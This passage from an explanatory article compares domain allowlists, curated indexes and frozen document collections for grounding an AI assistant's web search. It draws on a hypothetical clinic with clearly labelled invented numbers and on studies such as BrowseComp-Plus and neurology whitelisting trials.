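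*Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (2024) describes one way to write suitable questions, using facts with start and end dates from the public database Wikidata. The researchers selected facts that had changed between November 2021 and April 2024, and annotators found a news article to confirm each version. The researchers then used templates to turn the facts into 1,409 questions. To compare two lists of sites, a tester would look for points on which the sites disagree. The tester should also confirm that each collection contains its own answer, because otherwise the model has no source to follow.

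There seems to be no published swap test of a commercial site filter. The available experiments compare a restricted search with an open one, which shows whether the restriction has an effect but not whether one list can replace another. Luo and Peng came closer by replacing a correct sentence with a wrong one in a document from a closed collection.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the clinic opens a branch in London and wants its assistant to follow British guidance there. The clinic replaces an allowlist of `cdc.gov` and `fda.gov` with one of `nhs.uk` and `nice.org.uk`. The US and Britain have different vaccination schedules, so the clinic writes 100 questions that have a different answer in each country. All the results below are invented.

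| Active allowlist | US answer | British answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| US sites | 94 | 2 | 4 |
| British sites | 15 | 80 | 5 |

Here $F$ is 87% and $W$ is 8.5%. The errors are lopsided, as they would be if the model had learned more about American schedules in training. But the clinic can't tell from these totals where the 15 American answers in London came from.

The clinic therefore searches everything the model retrieved for those 15 questions. If a page states the American answer, the clinic removes that page from the results and reruns the question several times, since answers vary.

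| What the records show | Answers | British after removing the page | Still American |
|---|---|---|---|
| A page from outside the allowlist gives the US answer | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| A permitted British page repeats the US answer | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| No retrieved page gives the US answer | 6 | – | 6 |

Three answers therefore came from retrieval leaks and four from copied material. The other eight probably came from memory, and the clinic can check this by asking the same questions with search switched off. If the clinic had read the records without removing any pages, it would have blamed the filter for four answers and memory for only six.

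The clinic would fix each problem differently. It would report the leaks to the vendor and perhaps narrow its entries to exclude the copied material. For the eight remembered answers, it would need a stricter instruction to use only the sources.

To remove single pages like this, the clinic would need to run its own search and fetch servers.

### A frozen collection

BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the web-browsing test BrowseComp that uses a fixed set of documents, is a current example of the alternative to live search. To build it, Chen, Ma and colleagues (*BrowseComp-Plus*, 2026) gave OpenAI's o3 model each BrowseComp question with its answer and told it to find web pages supporting each clue. They saved the pages, and 14 students spent over 400 hours checking that the evidence was sufficient and looking for more where it wasn't. The finished test includes 830 of the original 1,266 questions.

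A collection of only supporting pages would be too easy to search, so the researchers added distractors. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, and a Google search service returned up to 100 results for each query. The collection has 100,195 documents, with about 6 supporting documents and 76 distractors per question on average.

The agent searches and reads only these saved copies, so a redirect or a later edit can't change what it reads. In *HybridResearcher* (2026), for example, the fetch tool looks up a document by its identification number and never requests the page's live address.

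Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5 in several ways:

| What GPT-5 could use | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Memory only | 26.2% |
| The collection, with a search that matches words | 55.9% |
| The collection, with a neural search model | 70.1% |
| Google's live search | 59.9% |

The score with Google isn't a fair measure of live search against a frozen collection, because the researchers built the collection around the questions. The two middle rows are more useful to an operator because they show that a better retriever added 14 points with the same documents. Anyone who wants to reproduce an assistant's answers therefore has to keep the retriever fixed as well as the documents.

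GPT-5's score from memory is also surprisingly high for such obscure questions. Most of the other models scored below 5%, and the researchers suspect that BrowseComp may have been in the training data for GPT-5 and o3.

Newer systems have nearly solved the test. In *CORE*, Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) report a score of 94.9% for GPT-5.4 with search software that finds relevant passages and gives the model only the most useful extract from each. The same model scored 84.7% and 91.5% with two other sets of search software. Alibaba's Tongyi agent scored 4.6% without tools and 80.1% with the new software, so almost everything it got right depended on the collection. This is promising for swapping one collection for another, but nobody tested that by replacing the documents with ones that gave different answers.

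Vuong and colleagues also tested much larger frozen collections. On a copy of English Wikipedia from November 1, 2023, with about 6.1 million articles, GPT-5.4 answered 51.3% of 232 questions correctly. On ClimbMix, a set of 553 million web documents, it answered 68.4% of 57 questions correctly. The two collections were tested with different questions, so these scores don't isolate the effect of collection size.

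ClimbMix shows why removing knowledge is harder than removing a document. Its 57 questions have 6,695 relevant documents, about 117 each, because many documents state the same facts. GPT-5.4 retrieved about a fifth of the relevant documents and still answered most of the questions. If an operator deleted one page that gave a withdrawn dose from a collection like this, the assistant could easily find the dose on another page.

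### Four arrangements compared

The table applies the four requirements to the clinic's main options.

| Requirement | Allowlist over the live web | Stored pages only | Curated or licensed index | Frozen collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the contents | Sites only | Sites only | Sites or publishers, if the vendor names them | Every document |
| Keep them the same | No | Until the vendor updates its copies | Until the vendor updates its index | Yes |
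| Remove a document | By blocking its site or, with some tools, its path | By blocking its site | Depends on the vendor | Yes |
| Change answers by replacing the contents | Probably, but untested | Probably, but untested | By selecting other sources or changing vendors | Yes, except for answers from memory |

An allowlist over the live web is the easiest of these to replace, since the clinic only has to edit five lines. But the edit changes where the assistant may look, and the clinic never sees the whole body of text it has switched from or to.

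The second column describes a search with OpenAI's `external_web_access` setting turned off. This is closer to searching a fixed collection, but the clinic gets no snapshot that it can search again next month.

A contract for a curated index could fill some of the gaps, for instance by requiring the vendor to list the documents and announce changes. The clinic would still need to know what was in the index, as Valyu's leaks on PubMedQA show.

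A frozen collection automatically meets the first three requirements, which is why Wang and colleagues recommend testing search agents in an isolated collection that every agent shares. The documents in a frozen collection may still be false or out of date.

### Why the same allowlist gives different pages next week

Suppose a patient asks the clinic's assistant about semaglutide and hair loss on two consecutive Mondays. The allowlist hasn't changed, but the second answer cites different papers from the first.

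The simplest explanation is that PubMed has added papers since the first Monday. The vendor may also have collected a new copy of an old page, or changed its ranking. Chen and colleagues point out that search companies don't disclose their ranking methods, so an outsider can't tell when one changes.

New pages can also affect the ranking of pages that haven't changed. A search that matches words gives more weight to rare ones. In a simple version, the weight of a word is $\log(N/n)$, where $N$ is the number of documents in the index and $n$ is the number that contain the word. If PubMed adds many papers about semaglutide, that word gets less weight and "hair" counts for relatively more. In a neural search, an old page can keep its score but drop down the list because new pages score higher.

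In an earlier version of their paper, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured this effect by keeping all the original documents in BrowseComp-Plus and adding millions of general web pages, which made it nearly 100 times larger. With the neural search, the share of supporting documents in the top five results fell from 14.5% to 11.6%, and one small model's accuracy fell from 10.4% to 7.1%. Word matching improved slightly, probably because the larger collection gave better estimates of which words are rare.

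The agent's queries also vary from run to run. The clinic can distinguish this variation from changes in the search by saving Monday's queries and running them again a week later. If the saved queries return the same pages, the agent probably caused the difference.

Changing vendors would probably change the results much more. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) reports that AI search engines shared only 38% of domains with traditional ones. An allowlist would limit two vendors to the same sites, but they could still index different pages from those sites and rank them differently.

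### Trusted sites and accuracy in medicine

A restricted search may give better answers than an open one even if it isn't a fixed body of knowledge. *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, Epping and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Perplexity's own site filter. The study used 130 neurology questions based on guidelines from the American Academy of Neurology, half of them factual and half describing a patient. Three Perplexity models answered each question four times with the open web and four times with only `aan.com` and `neurology.org`. Neurologists graded the answers without knowing which system had written them.

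| Model | Correct with the open web | Correct with the two sites |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60% | 78% |
| Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% |

The weakest model gained the most from the restriction. When it cited at least one nonprofessional source, such as a blog or news site, its odds of a better grade were about half as high as when it cited none. The strongest model also did better with the restriction, but its grades were not significantly linked to the sources it cited. For the two stronger models, most of the gain came from turning incomplete or slightly wrong answers into correct ones, and the share of plainly wrong answers hardly changed.

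The restricted models also compared well with systems built on selected medical sources. OpenEvidence, which searches an index of biomedical literature, got 82% right. In an earlier test with the same questions, a GPT-4o system with direct access to only the relevant guidelines scored one or two points below the two stronger restricted models. The systems used different language models, so these results don't show that a restricted search is better than a fixed collection. *Evaluating the First CE‐Marked LLM‐Based Chatbot for Evidence‐Based Neurology* later tested Prof. Valmed, a chatbot certified as a medical device in Europe, on the same questions. It answered over 75% correctly, significantly fewer than the best restricted Perplexity model.

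The experiment's questions suited the allowlist unusually well. They came from the academy's guidelines, which the academy publishes on the permitted sites, so the answers were almost certain to be there. Patients also ask about things that no guideline covers, or that another society's guideline covers better. A fairer test of clinical use would include questions collected before anyone chose the sites.

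The restriction also made the models more consistent, but not fully repeatable. Masanneck and colleagues ran every Perplexity query on the same day, March 18, 2025. With the open web, the weakest model's grades varied between runs for about a third of the questions. Sonar-Pro with the two permitted sites was among the steadiest combinations, but its grades still varied for 13% of the questions.

A restriction can't help much when the model already does well. In *A head-to-head comparison of the accuracy of commercially available large language models*, GPT-4 answered 98.9% of infection control questions acceptably when unrestricted and 97.9% when restricted to CDC material. The difference is well within the margin of error.

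### What a trusted collection leaves out

A narrow set of sources can also leave questions unanswered. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, before Iceland's August 2026 referendum on resuming talks to join the European Union. A public information service run by the University of Iceland wanted an assistant to answer citizens' questions. The researchers compared an open web search with an archive of about 670 expert-written answers on the same 287 questions.

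Five experts reviewed a sample of the results. In 35% of the web answers, they flagged at least one cited source, usually as untrustworthy or irrelevant. They flagged the archive's articles much less often, and only for being out of date. But the experts who wrote the archive finished it in 2013, and it often had nothing on current questions. The model then declined to answer. The clinic would want its assistant to do the same, but a citizen who asked about the referendum got no answer.

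Most of the difference in quality between the two disappeared when Einarsson and colleagues set aside whether the answer addressed the question at all. They also found that fluent, relevant web answers were no more likely to have sound sources, so readers couldn't have judged the sources by the quality of the writing.

The researchers didn't enforce an allowlist in this experiment. They listed trusted domains in the model's instructions, which raised the share of citations to those domains only from 12% to 21%. An enforced list would presumably do better on trust than the open web and better on coverage than an archive from 2013, but the size of these improvements depends on which sites are on the list.

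### Who chooses the list

In Iceland, the trusted domains came from a doctoral student's fact-checking project. The project documented its classifications and was a reasonable place to start, but using it gave one person's project some influence over what a public service would tell voters. Einarsson and colleagues are cautious about restricting sources because a public body that picks them also limits what citizens can easily find. They mention letting users choose the domains for their own questions as a lighter alternative.

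The team behind *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) tried to avoid picking sites by hand. It built an allowlist for Japan from groups that other institutions had already vetted:

- domain types that the Japanese registry issues only to verified organisations, such as `go.jp` for government and `co.jp` for companies
- 73 members of the country's newspaper association
- 1,029 companies listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange
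- 322 domains that Japanese Wikipedia cited at least twice on pages about politics, incidents, disasters and elections

The team removed overlaps, which left 1,397 entries, and finalized the list before running any searches. Anyone can inspect and dispute the rules, which is harder when an expert approves sites one by one. But the rules combine different kinds of trust. The registry checks that a company exists, not that its claims are true, so `co.jp` could admit a supplement seller's advice. Wikipedia's editors also influenced which entries made the list, probably without knowing it.

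A list this long is too long for OpenAI's filter, which takes up to 100 entries. The team instead filtered after ranking, keeping up to 10 matches from the top 30 results of a Google search service.

The clinic has an easier task, because its doctors can agree on a few official sources. They still have to decide whose guidance applies when the WHO and the CDC disagree, and whether a patient living abroad should get American advice. Someone should record who approved each site and when, because otherwise the clinic can't tell later whether a missing site was left out on purpose.

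### When an allowlist is enough

An allowlist is a sensible choice for many clinics. It takes minutes to set up, and nobody has to copy documents or maintain an index. If the FDA publishes a new warning, the assistant may find it within days, whereas a frozen collection stays out of date until someone updates it. The Icelandic archive shows how outdated a collection can become when nobody does. The neurology results suggest that two well-chosen sites can match or beat a specialised medical product, at least on questions those sites cover. If patients mainly need a correct answer with a link to a trustworthy page, they may never notice that the underlying collection has changed.

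An allowlist doesn't establish exactly what the assistant could have read. If a patient follows its advice and becomes ill, the clinic can't reconstruct the answer from the allowlist and a log of addresses. The clinic also can't promise that a withdrawn guideline is gone from every permitted page.

A clinic that needs both current information and a reliable record could route the assistant's searches of permitted sites through its own servers and save a dated copy of every page the model receives. Staff could then see what went into each answer and rerun the question with the same pages. The copies still wouldn't include everything the assistant might have found. For advice that must not change without approval, such as dosing instructions, the clinic could put the approved documents in a small frozen collection and keep live search for everything else.
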